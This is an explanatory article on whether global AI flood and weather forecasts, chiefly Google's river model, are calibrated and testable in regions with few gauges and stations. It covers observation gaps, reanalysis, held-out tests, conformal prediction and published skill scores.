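# Calibration and accountability of global AI forecasts in regions with few observations

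## Why global forecasts reach places that were barely observed

Global AI forecasting systems are computer models, trained on past measurements, that predict floods, weather or harvests for much of the inhabited world at once. One of them, Google's flood service, covered places in 150 countries where more than two billion people live by August 2026, according to Hunt (2026) in *Ask a Scientist*. Many of these places are under-observed, meaning they have too few weather stations, river gauges or field surveys to train a model well or to check it. This shortage makes it hard to tell whether forecasts are calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. It is also hard to decide who should answer for a forecast that fails where nobody could have tested it beforehand.

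Hydrologists traditionally built a flood model for one river at a time, tuning it against a long record from a gauge on that river. They could not do this for an ungauged basin, a catchment with no streamflow record. The International Association of Hydrological Sciences made such basins its theme for the decade from 2003 to 2012, but concluded at the end that much of the success had come in gauged basins.

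### One model for every river

The newer systems make up for missing records by training a single model on all the rivers that have them. Each training example pairs inputs that are available everywhere (satellite rainfall estimates, temperature, terrain, soil) with the day's streamflow measured at a particular gauge. Training fits one set of parameters to the measurements from thousands of gauges together. Because slope and soil are among the inputs, the model can relate them to how a river responds to rain. For example, the same storm produces a sharper flood on steep, thin soil than on a forested plain.

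For an ungauged river, the developers supply the same inputs without a measured flow. The model then predicts the flow it has learned to associate with similar weather and terrain. This works well if the training gauges include similar rivers, but the model also returns a prediction when the river is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike those it was trained on.

### From satellite to phone

Suppose heavy rain falls on a West African tributary that has never had a river gauge. NASA estimates that rain from satellite readings in a product called IMERG. The US weather agency NOAA publishes a second estimate, interpolated from rain gauges. For the days ahead, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body, runs a physical model of the atmosphere, and Google DeepMind supplies GraphCast, an AI weather model. Google Research's *Our Models* does not list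 river levels among Google's inputs. Unless Google states otherwise, it uses no real-time data from governments, evidently apart from NASA's and NOAA's public products.

Google Research averages each product over the tributary's catchment and adds fixed attributes of the land. The version described in *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (Cohen, Amira and colleagues, 2026) uses 92 of these attributes. The river model is a long short-term memory network, a neural network that carries a running state from one day to the next, much as a catchment carries stored water. It steps through 365 days of past weather to reach the basin's present condition, then through seven days of forecast weather, producing a probability distribution over streamflow for each of those seven days. The curve on Flood Hub, Google's public map, shows the median of each distribution.

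Google next compares the forecast with a warning level, the height at which it expects the river to flood. Where Google runs alerts jointly with government agencies, those agencies supply the level, according to Google's *SOS Alerts FAQs*. For its global forecasts, Google doesn't mention an agency at this step and says only that levels are usually based on historical floods. If a river has no measured history, the record of past floods has to come from another source, such as satellite images or the model's own simulation of earlier decades.

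A second model, trained on radar images of past floods, converts the river forecast into a map of the land likely to flood, which Google uses to decide whom to notify. Google publishes a forecast if the data behind it meet "a high accuracy bar" and sends phone notifications only above "an even higher confidence bar". Its FAQs give no figure for either bar. The notifications go to people in the affected area who have location services switched on and the Google app installed, so they don't reach a farmer with a basic phone.

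Other organisations can use the forecast or pass it on. Google Research's *Flood forecasting resources* lists email alerts, a data feed for governments and aid organisations, and two firms, Deltares and WNI, that make the output available to their clients. Hunt reports that in 2025 the charity GiveDirectly used the feed to pay families in Kogi, Nigeria, before the water rose. Google's *What are the Different Models?* says the company also works with governments, the UN and charities to distribute alerts. But as Google describes it, the global chain does not require the national service (the state's own meteorological or hydrological agency, which normally issues official warnings) to handle the forecast before it reaches a phone.

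### How little anyone measures

Only a few per cent of the world's watersheds have a stream gauge, and countries with larger economies tend to share more data. Across 117 countries, the total years of daily streamflow data in the Global Runoff Data Centre, the main international archive, correlate with gross domestic product (GDP) at r = 0.611, with both on logarithmic scales. This leaves more than 60% of the variation unexplained. Because the comparison uses total GDP, not income per head, part of the correlation may reflect that large countries have both bigger economies and more rivers. The archive also includes only the data that countries share, so a global model has no gauge data for a river whose records a ministry has not published.

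More data has not so far evened out this imbalance. Google nearly tripled its training set between two versions of its model, from 5,680 gauges to 15,980, but Cohen (2024) reports in *An improved flood forecasting AI model, trained and evaluated globally* that the added gauges are in Europe, North America and South America. The expansion seems to have done little for Africa or most of Asia.

Weather stations are also unevenly distributed. More surface stations report in Germany than in all of Africa, a continent about 85 times its size, according to figures from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO, the UN's weather agency) and the World Bank cited by Eos (2025). The average density of African stations that meet WMO standards is an eighth of what WMO recommends. Africa has less than a third of the stations it once had. In Rwanda, the number of stations reporting fell from more than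 50 to fewer than 10 during and after the 1994 genocide. Coverage took nearly 15 years to recover, leaving a gap in the record that new stations cannot fill.

A WMO rule, reproduced by the European observing programme EUCOS, requires countries to keep surface stations no more than 200 kilometres apart and to take hourly observations. This has been mandatory since 2023, according to Markus Repnik, who directs the Systematic Observations Financing Facility (SOFF), a UN fund for weather observations. In the least developed countries and small island states, only 9% of the required surface stations and 13% of the required upper-air stations, which mostly launch balloons, report to standard, according to SOFF's *Annual Programme Narrative Progress Report* (2026). Seven surface stations report across 39 fragile and conflict-affected states.

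Some of the shortfall comes from stations that exist but do not report regularly. The Global Climate Observing System, an international monitoring programme, expected 480 monthly reports from 40 Pacific stations between April 2025 and March 2026 and recorded 246, or 51% (GCOS, 2026). This figure is measured against a lower standard than SOFF's 9%, because GCOS expects one report a month from each designated station, while SOFF expects hourly reports from a network of the required density.

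For crops, measurements of the harvest itself are scarce. No standard instrument records a field's yield throughout the season, so somebody has to cut and weigh a sample or ask the farmer. Official statistics often give only an average for a district or a country. Some instruments track vegetation more continuously, such as towers that measure the exchange of carbon dioxide and water between plants and air, but Mozaffari, Duarte and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information* that these are concentrated in Europe and North America.

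### Three kinds of scarcity

"Data-poor" can mean that a place lacks data to train a model, live data to run it, or data to check the result. A place can lack one of these and have the others, and each gap needs a different remedy.

A shortage of training data is the easiest kind to fix later, because old records can still be used. Google's training period starts in 1980, so a gauge that closed in 1995 still adds years of measured flow, and a national service's unpublished archive would too. In *The next chapter in flood resilience*, Nearing and Cohen present Google's release of its model code partly as a way for such services to train on their own records without giving them up. Hardly any records of urban flash floods existed, so Google used its language model Gemini to extract 2.6 million past floods from more than five million news reports. The resulting dataset includes only floods that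 journalists covered. Google limits its urban flash flood forecasts to densely populated areas, with more than roughly 100 people per square kilometre.

A closed gauge can't provide live input. Today's forecast needs today's rain, and the weather models need today's observations to start from. The second version of Google's river model still works when a weather product is missing, because it averages over whichever products are present. This doesn't protect it against a product that arrives on time but is poor. NOAA's rain analysis supplies a value for a grid cell far from any reporting gauge, just as it does for one in a dense network.

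SOFF reports that in ECMWF's experiments, adding live observations from the ground and the upper air in poorly covered regions reduced weather forecast error by over 30% for Africa and by up to 20% for the Pacific islands. The gain for a seven-day AI flood forecast remains unknown; SOFF's steering committee endorsed further work on forecasts one to five days ahead and on AI-based forecasting only in October 2025.

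Data for checking the result are the hardest to replace. Google's latest evaluation covers 2016 to 2023, so it cannot use the gauge that closed in 1995. Cohen describes a partial substitute for places without a gauge. Her team looks for past floods in satellite radar images and checks whether they coincide with modelled flows above the 10-year return period, a level that a river exceeds about once in ten years. The satellite revisits a place only every 12 days, so it misses many floods. The team also accepts a location if a nearby and hydrologically similar one has passed, which let it validate 30% more locations. A match in the images is evidence that the model placed high water at the right time. It is much weaker evidence that the model got the amount of water right, and it provides very little evidence about whether a stated probability was right.

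In November 2024 Google added nearly 250,000 forecast points in 150 countries to a Flood Hub layer meant for experts. They include "virtual gauges" without a verified forecast, which means either that Google could not check the forecast or that it checked and found the forecast inadequate.

### Reanalysis, the map without gaps

Much of the weather data that fills these gaps comes from reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines a physical model with whatever observations exist. ECMWF produces the main one, ERA5. It starts from a short forecast, corrects it towards the observations for that time, runs the model onward from the corrected state, and repeats this across decades. The result is a grid of the atmosphere with a value for every place and hour, which is why most leading AI weather models train on it.

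Mozaffari and colleagues argue that the completeness of reanalysis data is misleading. Over Europe, dense observations keep correcting the model. Where stations are few, the corrections are weaker and the values depend more on the model's physics. Rainfall, the variable that matters most for floods, comes largely from that physics even where stations are plentiful. An AI system trained on this data becomes a "model-of-a-model" and can inherit the original model's errors. For example, researchers have found systematic errors in ERA5's air temperatures over the Ethiopian highlands, and reanalyses show a drying of the southern and central Amazon that is absent from observational records.

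River models also train on reanalysis. Cohen and colleagues wanted to train on streamflow back to 1980, but the archive of ECMWF's operational forecasts begins around 2012 and GraphCast's around 2016. For the earlier years they substituted ERA5-Land, a reanalysis of land conditions. They argue that ERA5 shares its underlying physics with ECMWF's forecasts and that GraphCast trained on ERA5, so the reanalysis and forecast data should have similar distributions. This is a reasonable assumption, but reanalysis is reconstructed with hindsight and contains no forecast error, while the model runs on forecasts when in use. The full title of *AIFL* (2026) indicates that this rival global model was trained first on ERA5-Land and then fine-tuned on data from ECMWF's forecasting system.

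Developers also use reanalysis as the truth against which they score AI weather models. This is a fair test in well-observed regions, but where observations are sparse, a good score may mainly mean that the AI reproduces ECMWF's model.

### Held-out tests

Developers estimate how a model will do in ungauged basins by leaving some gauged basins out of training, having the model predict them, and comparing the predictions with the measurements. These held-out tests can also exclude periods of time. Google's river model uses a year of weather for each prediction, so to test it on 2020, Cohen and colleagues removed 2019 and 2021 from training as well.

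The meaning of the score depends on which places the developers withhold. In the main test of its first global model, Google split 5,680 gauges at random into ten groups and predicted each group with a model trained on the other nine. Under a random split, a withheld gauge often has a neighbour in the training data, perhaps on the same river and under the same storms. The score therefore measures how well the model predicts an ungauged river surrounded by gauged ones, a fairly common situation in Europe.

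Google also ran stricter tests, withholding one continent at a time, one of 13 climate zones at a time, or whole groups of watersheds that share no river outlet. With all of Africa removed, the model has to predict African rivers from relations found on other continents. This is closer to the situation in a region with hardly any public records, but it is somewhat too severe because the operational model does train on the African gauges that exist. Skill is the improvement over a simple reference such as the long-run average, and the model's true skill in such a region probably falls between its scores on the random and continental tests.

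Google tested the second version on a single withheld set instead of using the ten-way rotation. The published comparison of the two versions, on 1,222 shared basins, therefore reflects a change in the test as well as in the model.

However the data are split, all of these designs can test forecasts only in basins that have a gauge. Those basins have one because somebody once had a reason to put it there, such as a dam, a city or a border treaty, and the means to maintain it. If unmeasured rivers are drier or more remote than the ones in the test, the score may not apply to them.

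## What calibration means and why it cannot be checked without observations

Scores from held-out tests mostly measure how close predicted flows came to measured ones. But Google's river model outputs a probability distribution, and someone deciding whether to move cattle off a flood plain also needs to know whether the stated chance of a flood is right.

*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) distinguishes calibration from sharpness, which is how concentrated the forecast distribution is. A river forecast of 3 to 4 metres is sharper than one of 1 to 6 metres. The paper recommends making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

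Google could compute the sharpness of its forecasts for any river, because sharpness depends only on the forecasts. Calibration also depends on the outcomes, so a service can show that its forecasts for an ungauged river are as sharp as those for the Rhine without knowing whether they are as well calibrated.

The formal definition compares the forecast distribution F with the distribution G that really generates the outcome. According to the forecast, the river has a probability p of staying below the level F⁻¹(p). The real probability is G(F⁻¹(p)). Forecasts are calibrated if this real probability, averaged over a long series of cases (days, places or both), equals p for every p between 0 and 1. Nobody observes G, so statisticians instead count how often the river stayed below the level.

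### How to measure it

Analysts usually check the calibration of forecasts for yes-or-no events, such as a river passing its warning level, with a reliability diagram. They group forecasts by stated probability and plot how often the event followed in each group. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. If floods followed only 50 of 100 forecasts of 70%, the point for that group lies below the diagonal, and an aid agency that pays out when the forecast reaches 70% is paying too often.

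The diagram needs many cases. With only 20 forecasts of 70%, even a perfectly calibrated system would quite often show an observed frequency of 60% or 80%. *Radar Maxima* (2025), an evaluation of short-range forecasts of heavy rain, uses a year of forecasts at 399 stations. Calibration is even harder to check for rare events, since a river passes its 5-year flood level only about twice in a decade.

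For quantities such as flow or temperature, analysts can count the share of outcomes that fell inside the prediction interval. Correct coverage is a fairly weak test, as Gneiting and colleagues showed by simulating 10,000 forecasts. For each forecast, they drew a mean at random and then an outcome around that mean. An "ideal" forecaster knew the mean. A "climatological" forecaster ignored it and always issued the long-run distribution. "Hamill's forecaster" assigned each case at random to one of three students, one of whom always forecast too high, one too low, and one with too wide a spread.

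| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width | CRPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 |

All of the students' forecasts were wrong, but their errors cancelled out in the coverage. The last column, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), does separate the three forecasters because it penalises both poor calibration and a lack of sharpness. For a forecast distribution F and an outcome x, it is

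CRPS(F, x) = ∫ [F(y) − 1(x ≤ y)]² dy = E|X − x| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here 1(x ≤ y) equals 1 if the outcome is at or below y and 0 otherwise, and X and X′ are independent random draws from the forecast. The first term on the right is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome. The second term offsets part of the penalty for spread.

Suppose three equally likely forecasts put a river at 2, 4 and 6 metres, and it reaches 5. The average distance to the outcome is 1.67 metres and the average distance between two draws is 1.78 metres. The CRPS is the first minus half the second, or 1.67 − 0.89 = 0.78 metres. If all three forecasts had been 4 metres, the CRPS would have been 1 metre, the ordinary absolute error, so the overconfident forecast scores worse even though its central value is the same.

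Every one of these measures needs the outcome x, which an ungauged river does not supply.

### A 90% interval that covers half

Suppose a service issues 90% intervals for the peak level of 1,050 rivers, of which 50 are poorly observed.

| Rivers | Number | Peaks inside the interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well observed | 1,000 | 920 | 92% |
| Poorly observed | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| All | 1,050 | 945 | 90% |

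The intervals cover the intended 90% of outcomes overall, but only half of those in the second group. If those 50 rivers have no gauges, the service can compute only the first row. It will find 92% coverage, conclude that its intervals are slightly too wide and perhaps narrow them, which would make coverage on the 50 rivers even worse. Overall coverage would also be 90% if the intervals covered 945 outcomes among the 1,000 rivers and none among the 50.

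*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem in medicine. A doctor's 95% intervals could be wrong for every patient under 25 and still be right 95% of the time overall, because they are right more than 95% of the time for older patients. Statisticians call this overall guarantee marginal coverage. Conditional coverage would require 95% for each individual patient, or each river. Earlier proofs cited in the paper show that a method that guarantees conditional coverage without assumptions about the data must give intervals of infinite expected length, at least when inputs vary continuously.

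A compromise is to guarantee 90% coverage for every group of at least a certain size. The 50 rivers make up 4.8% of the total. To protect any group of that size, the service could allow misses in only 10% × 4.8% = 0.48% of all cases. The 50 rivers would then have 90% coverage even if every miss fell on them. But the service would have to issue 99.5% intervals everywhere, which are about 1.7 times as wide as 90% intervals if errors follow a normal distribution. Barber and colleagues proved that no assumption-free method can do much better. The guarantee still requires data in which the poorly observed rivers appear in their true proportion.

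### New inputs and new relations

Coverage can fail in a new region for two reasons. Under covariate shift, the region has a different mix of inputs, but the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same. For example, the region may have a larger share of steep, dry catchments than the training set, but they respond to rain as steep, dry catchments elsewhere do. The relation itself can also change, so that the same recorded rain and terrain produce a different flow. An unrecorded dam upstream would cause this, as would porous rock missing from the soil map.

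A forecast model uses recorded inputs, which may be wrong. If a satellite product shows 40 mm of rain where 80 mm fell, the relation between recorded rain and river flow has changed, even though the river responds to actual rainfall as other rivers do. Sparse observation can therefore turn covariate shift into the harder problem of a changed relation between inputs and outcomes.

Covariate shift alone can make intervals miscalibrated. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) built 90% intervals for the noise made by aerofoils, then resampled their test data so that some inputs became more common. The relation between inputs and noise did not change, but coverage fell from 90.2% to 82.2%, probably because errors were larger for the inputs that became more common. Coverage can also rise, as in a numerical example in *Bayes with No Shame* (2026),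 where the test cases shifted towards inputs with less variable outcomes and 90% intervals covered 94.6% of outcomes.

A neural network will not reliably widen its intervals in such cases, because it learned how wide to make them from the training rivers. Training penalises intervals that are too narrow only for inputs that occurred in training. When the relation has changed, the inputs may still look familiar, so a check for unusual inputs can miss the change. Error scores alone are not enough to identify which kind of change caused the errors. For instance, *Do Foundation Model Embeddings Improve Cross-Country Crop Yield Generalisation?* (2026) reports negative R² for all nine models it tested on African countries left out of training, meaning their squared errors were larger than those from always predicting the average observed yield.

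Many forecasters estimate uncertainty by measuring how much the forecasts in a set, called an ensemble, disagree. Weather services create an ensemble by running a model from slightly different starting states of the atmosphere, and AI developers can also train the same network several times from different random starting values. But networks trained on the same river gauges have the same gaps in their data. If none of the rivers in the training data lies on porous rock, all the networks will tend to predict too much water in rivers that do, so they will tend to agree even when they are wrong.

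Suppose each member's error has a standard deviation of 1 metre, and any two members' errors have a correlation of 0.85. The members then scatter around their mean with a standard deviation of √0.15, or 0.39 metres. The mean's own error has a standard deviation of about √0.85, or 0.92 metres, however many members the developer adds. If the errors are normal, a 90% interval based on the members' scatter covers about 51% of outcomes, much like the intervals for the 50 rivers above.

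With enough observations, an analyst can check an ensemble's calibration by ranking each outcome among the ensemble members and plotting how often each rank occurs. A U-shaped plot often means the ensemble is too narrow, because outcomes fall too often near or beyond its extremes.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from errors that a model has already made on cases outside its training set. It works with any model. The common "split" version has four steps:

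1. Fit the model on part of the data and set aside m other cases with known outcomes, called calibration cases.
2. Give each calibration case a score, usually the absolute difference between prediction and outcome.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position (1 − α)(m + 1), rounded up, where α is the allowed share of misses. Call this score q.
4. For a new case, issue the prediction plus or minus q.

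With 99 calibration cases and α = 10%, q is the 90th smallest error. If q is 0.8 metres and the model predicts 4 metres, the interval runs from 3.2 to 4.8 metres. The new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. With fewer than nine calibration cases, the required position lies beyond the end of the list and the 90% interval becomes infinite.

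The argument requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. Rivers drawn at random from one pool meet this condition, but an ungauged river probably does not, because nobody places gauges at random. The guarantee is also only marginal. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), a standard tutorial, points out that it can hold even if all the errors happen in one group.

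Conformal prediction works well where outcomes are plentiful. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) applied it to AI weather ensembles whose raw coverage varied from place to place. For near-surface temperature, it brought coverage closer to 90% at the vast majority of grid points. This was possible because every grid point had a reference value.

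#### Weighting the calibration cases

Tibshirani and colleagues adapted the method to covariate shift by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the target region. The weight w(x) is the likelihood ratio, or how common the inputs x are in the target region relative to the calibration data. Step 3 then takes a weighted quantile of the errors, with the new case weighted too and its error set to infinity. In the aerofoil experiment, the true weights brought coverage back to 90.8%, and weights estimated by training a classifier to tell the two sets of inputs apart gave 91.0%. Neither set of weights required outcomes from the target.

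However, the method assumes that the relation between inputs and outcome is the same in both places. It also assumes that every kind of input in the target region occurs in the calibration data, and that the weights are accurate.

In an example with 100 gauged rivers, five resemble the target region and have a weight of 10 each, while the other 95 have a weight of 0.1 each. A common formula for the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², gives about seven. A new river with a weight of 10 has 14% of the total weight, all of it at an infinite error. A 90% interval can leave out only 10% of the weight, so the new river's interval is infinite.

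Practical adjustments can hide this problem. In the aerofoil experiment, one classifier sometimes assigned a probability of 1 to an input coming from the target set, which implies an infinite weight, so the researchers capped its probabilities at 0.99. That was reasonable because they had built the overlap into the experiment. In an under-observed region, the same cap could produce a finite interval for a river unlike any in the calibration data.

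Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, do without these assumptions. They fix the weights wᵢ in advance, for instance by giving more weight to recent data, and prove that the loss of coverage is at most Σwᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σwᵢ). Here dᵢ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much the distribution of the whole dataset changes if calibration case i and the new case swap places. The bound always holds, but dᵢ depends on how outcomes behave in the target region, so calculating it requires assumptions or data about those outcomes.

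#### Separate intervals for separate groups

The group-wise version, also known as Mondrian conformal prediction, computes a separate q for each region or climate zone from that group's own errors. It needs exchangeability only within each group. In simulations by US Census region, *pintervals* (2026) found that group-aware methods brought coverage in each region much closer to the target than the standard method did, although both had about the right coverage overall. In the example of the 50 rivers, computing q from their own errors would widen their intervals. But a region with fewer than nine outcomes gets an infinite 90% interval, and a region with none has no errors from which to compute q.

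Even with a separate q for every place, the intervals can fail in many places on the same day. Mariya (2026), in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Weather Forecasting*, tested such intervals for near-surface temperature against ERA5 for 2019 to 2021. Coverage in individual grid cells was close to the target, but the share of cells covered each day had roughly 3 to 10 times the variance it would have if the cells were independent.

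*Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) handles a region without outcomes differently, by treating the region itself as a random draw from a population of regions. The guarantee then holds on average over the regions that might have been drawn, not for any particular country. It also requires the new region to be exchangeable with the ones that have data, which is hard to defend for under-observed countries because they tend to have smaller economies and may differ in climate and terrain. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) extends the approach by using the first few outcomes from the new group, which somebody again has to measure.

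### Predicting across a gap in the map

Sen and Saha (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Spatially Dependent Data via Sequential Whitening*, tested what happens to conformal intervals when a whole region has no data. They used annual averages of fine-particle air pollution from 723 US monitors. When they withheld monitors at random, 90% intervals from three spatial methods covered between 88.7% and 89.8% of the measurements. When they withheld whole states, coverage fell to between 87.3% and 87.9%.

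That apparently small loss was very uneven across states. Among the 19 states with at least 16 monitors, the researchers' own method covered only 74% of measurements in the third they had identified as most at risk, against 98% in the third least at risk. They identified the risky states quite accurately, but they used outcomes from half of each state's monitors to do it.

This test was also fairly easy, because a withheld state usually had well-monitored neighbours, unlike a region with hardly any stations. Errors were correlated between monitors up to about 460 kilometres apart, and a typical monitor had around 69 others within that distance. In one of their simulations, Sen and Saha placed all the calibration points in a small patch far from the targets. One existing method then achieved only 85% coverage. Another, which gives more weight to nearby calibration points, returned infinite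 intervals for a quarter of the targets.

More satellite data alone would not solve the problem. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves that outcomes from one location and unlimited inputs from another do not, in general, determine how large a prediction set must be at the second location. The proof covers classifiers that return a set of possible labels, but the same reasoning applies to river forecasts.

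Two ungauged regions could have identical rainfall records, terrain and satellite images, yet the rivers in one could respond to rain as the training rivers do while some in the other rise twice as high. Without local outcomes, a forecaster has the same data for both regions and so has to issue the same intervals. Intervals wide enough for the second region are needlessly wide for the first. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves similarly that nobody can estimate a model's accuracy from inputs alone without assuming something about how the new data differ from the training data. Practical estimates of local reliability therefore depend on an assumed link between the region and places that have data.

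Han and colleagues stress that their result does not rule out guarantees under assumptions such as covariate shift or a limit on how much the two places can differ. But no one can confirm either assumption from the inputs alone.

Local outcomes can settle whether a forecast is calibrated in a region, and it may not take many. For a single group, the formula in Han and colleagues requires at least 36 independent outcomes to set a finite limit that covers 90% of cases with 95% confidence. Ordinary conformal prediction needs only nine, but it guarantees coverage only on average over possible calibration samples. Daily flows on one river are far from independent, since today's flow is usually close to yesterday's. If the forecast is for the highest flow of the year, 36 outcomes means 36 years at one gauge, or fewer years at several gauges far enough apart that the same storms don't flood them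 all.

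## River flood forecasts in basins without gauges

Google's river model gives a probability distribution for every forecast, but the two papers that test the model worldwide score only a single predicted flow and don't check whether the probabilities are right. The papers are still the main evidence on how much skill a flood forecast loses without local measurements, although a dispute over how to count a flood has made it unclear how much skill there was to begin with.

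### How the model arrives at a probability

The long short-term memory network (LSTM) in Google's model keeps several hundred numbers called cells, which it updates for each day of weather. If c is the content of one cell, then

cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · gₜ

The forget gate f, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of the cell's content kept from the previous day. The input gate i sets how much the network adds of a new value g, computed from the day's weather and the attributes of the land. A third gate controls how strongly the cell affects that day's output. A cell whose forget gate stays at 0.98 still holds about 55% of its content after 30 days, much as groundwater would. At 0.5 it keeps only about 12% after three days, which is closer to how a steep hillside drains. The network learns these roles by finding gate settings that reproduce the measured flows. Its input covers a full year of weather,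 which gives the slow cells time to fill.

The first version used one LSTM for past weather and another for the forecast days. Cohen and colleagues found that switching between the two could make the predicted flow jump on the first forecast day for reasons unrelated to the weather. Version 2 runs continuously through the past and forecast days.

From the state of its cells, the network produces a distribution for each day. In the first version this is an asymmetric Laplace distribution, which has a peak at some flow m and falls away exponentially on both sides, usually faster on one side than on the other. If a is the average length of the upper tail and b that of the lower tail, the chance that the flow exceeds a level L above the peak is

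P(flow > L) = a / (a + b) · e^(−(L − m)/a)

Suppose the distribution peaks at 400 cubic metres per second (m³/s) and the river floods at 600. With a = 100 and b = 50, the chance of a flood is 9%. Raising a to 200 increases the chance to 29%, although the most likely flow stays the same. Version 2 uses a weighted sum of several such distributions, a method that Daniel Klotz and co-workers described in 2022.

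During training, the network's penalty depends on how much probability it gave to the flow the gauge then measured. For a single asymmetric Laplace distribution, the penalty for a flow y above the peak m is ln(a + b) + (y − m)/a, where a and b set the lengths of the upper and lower tails. A longer upper tail reduces the penalty when a flood exceeds the prediction but increases it slightly on days when the prediction was about right. The network therefore learns to lengthen the upper tail in conditions where the training rivers often rose higher than it predicted.

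*AIFL*, the paper on ECMWF's rival model, credits this kind of training with "inherent probabilistic calibration". That claim is too strong for an ungauged river, because the length of the forecast distribution's tail is learned entirely from other rivers.

To test the first version, Google trained three networks, took the median of each one's distribution and averaged the three medians. For version 2, Cohen and colleagues scored the mean of the distribution, which is generally higher than the median when the upper tail is longer. The Flood Hub map shows the median, so users see a slightly different curve from the one tested. Neither paper reports how often the measured flow fell inside a prediction interval.

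This limits what we can learn about calibration from the flood scores. The median passes a flood level only if the stated chance of a flood is above 50%, so the scoring treats both 9% and 29% in the example above as "no flood". Even a perfectly calibrated model could miss most rare floods, because it would seldom give one a chance above 50%. A low score is evidence that the model cannot identify floods in advance, but its probabilities could still be well calibrated.

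### The first global test

Google published the test of its model's first version in 2024. The test used the ten-way random split of 5,680 gauges and also left the test years out of training. It compared the model with the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), which ECMWF runs for the European Union's Copernicus emergency service. GloFAS uses physical equations to turn weather into runoff and carry it down the rivers. Its developers tune it where there are gauges and apply the settings to similar catchments without them.

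The main score, F1, combines two questions: how many of the warnings were right, and how many of the floods had a warning?

precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)

recall = hits / (hits + misses)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a river floods ten times and a model issues eight warnings, four of them correct, precision is 50%, recall is 40% and F1 is 0.44. F1 leaves out the many days with neither a flood nor a warning. If it counted them, a model that never predicted a flood would score almost perfectly.

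For 5-year floods, the AI model's average F1 ranged from 0.21 at gauges in South America to 0.46 in the Southwest Pacific. GloFAS's average ranged from 0.15 in South America to 0.32 in Europe. At a gauge where precision and recall are both 0.21, the model misses about four in five floods, and about four in five of its warnings are false. These scores are for the current day, so they don't include errors in the weather forecast.

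The AI model had a higher F1 score than GloFAS at 70% of gauges for 2-year floods, 60% for 5-year floods and 49% for 10-year floods. For 10-year floods, GloFAS did better at only about a quarter of gauges, and many were tied. Scores for single gauges are unreliable at this level because most gauges with a full record had only about four such floods in the test period, 1984 to 2021. Averaged by continent, the AI model's lead was statistically significant except for 1-year floods in Africa and 5- and 10-year floods in Asia.

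The comparison favored GloFAS in one respect, because its developers had already tuned their physical model at 1,144 of the test gauges, while Google withheld every test gauge from its AI model. Probably the best result in the paper is that the AI model still scored about as well as GloFAS at those 1,144 gauges, on the measure that GloFAS's developers had used for tuning.

Google reported that its forecasts up to five days ahead were as reliable as GloFAS's estimates for the current day, but it could not compare the two systems five days ahead because it had no full-year archive of past forecasts from the current GloFAS version. Google also concluded that it had raised forecast skill in Africa to roughly the level available in Europe. Its benchmark for Europe was GloFAS, although national services there often have models tuned to their own rivers. The comparison with GloFAS also excluded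 rivers that drain less than 500 km², where floods tend to rise fastest.

All these F1 scores come from the random split. Google reported only general scores for the daily flow curve in the stricter tests, such as withholding a whole continent, so the paper gives no F1 score for African floods from a model trained without African gauges. Google also used catchment attributes to predict where the model would do well, with moderate success.

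### Version 2 and the value of a local record

The April 2026 paper on version 2 drops F1 and relies mainly on the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), which compares the model's squared errors with those from always predicting the river's average flow:

NSE = 1 − Σ(observed − predicted)² / Σ(observed − average observed)²

A perfect forecast has a Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) of 1, and a forecast that always predicts the river's average flow has an NSE of 0. An NSE of 0.83 means that the forecast's squared errors are 17% as large as those from always predicting the average. Because the score covers every day, a forecast that only repeats a river's usual wet and dry seasons can score well above 0. A high NSE is therefore weak evidence that a model predicts unusual floods.

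Cohen and colleagues ran the model on 1,222 basins for 2016 to 2023, once with each basin's own history in the training data ("gauged") and once without ("ungauged"). Even the gauged version received no live river measurements. They also ran version 2 without GraphCast's weather forecasts to see how much those forecasts contributed.

| Model | Gauged NSE, same day | Typical loss without local data | Gauged NSE, 7 days ahead | Typical loss without local data | Ungauged NSE, 7 days ahead |
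|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2 | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Version 2 without GraphCast | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.37 |

The NSE values are medians across basins, and the typical loss is the median of the individual basins' losses, so subtracting 0.12 from 0.83 does not give the ungauged median. Seven days ahead, the gap between the two medians for the full model is 0.16, larger than the typical loss of 0.10, possibly because some basins have much larger losses than the typical one.

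The first version also had a median of 0.37 in ungauged basins seven days ahead. The new architecture and the near-tripling of the training gauges therefore brought no gain there, and the whole improvement came from GraphCast. This fits with Google having added the new gauges in Europe and the Americas. Google also changed the test between versions, so the comparison is not quite like for like.

GraphCast improved forecasts more in gauged basins than in ungauged ones. Perhaps the network needs a river's gauge record to learn how errors in GraphCast's rainfall forecasts affect that river. As a result, version 2 is better than the first version everywhere on average but depends more on local data.

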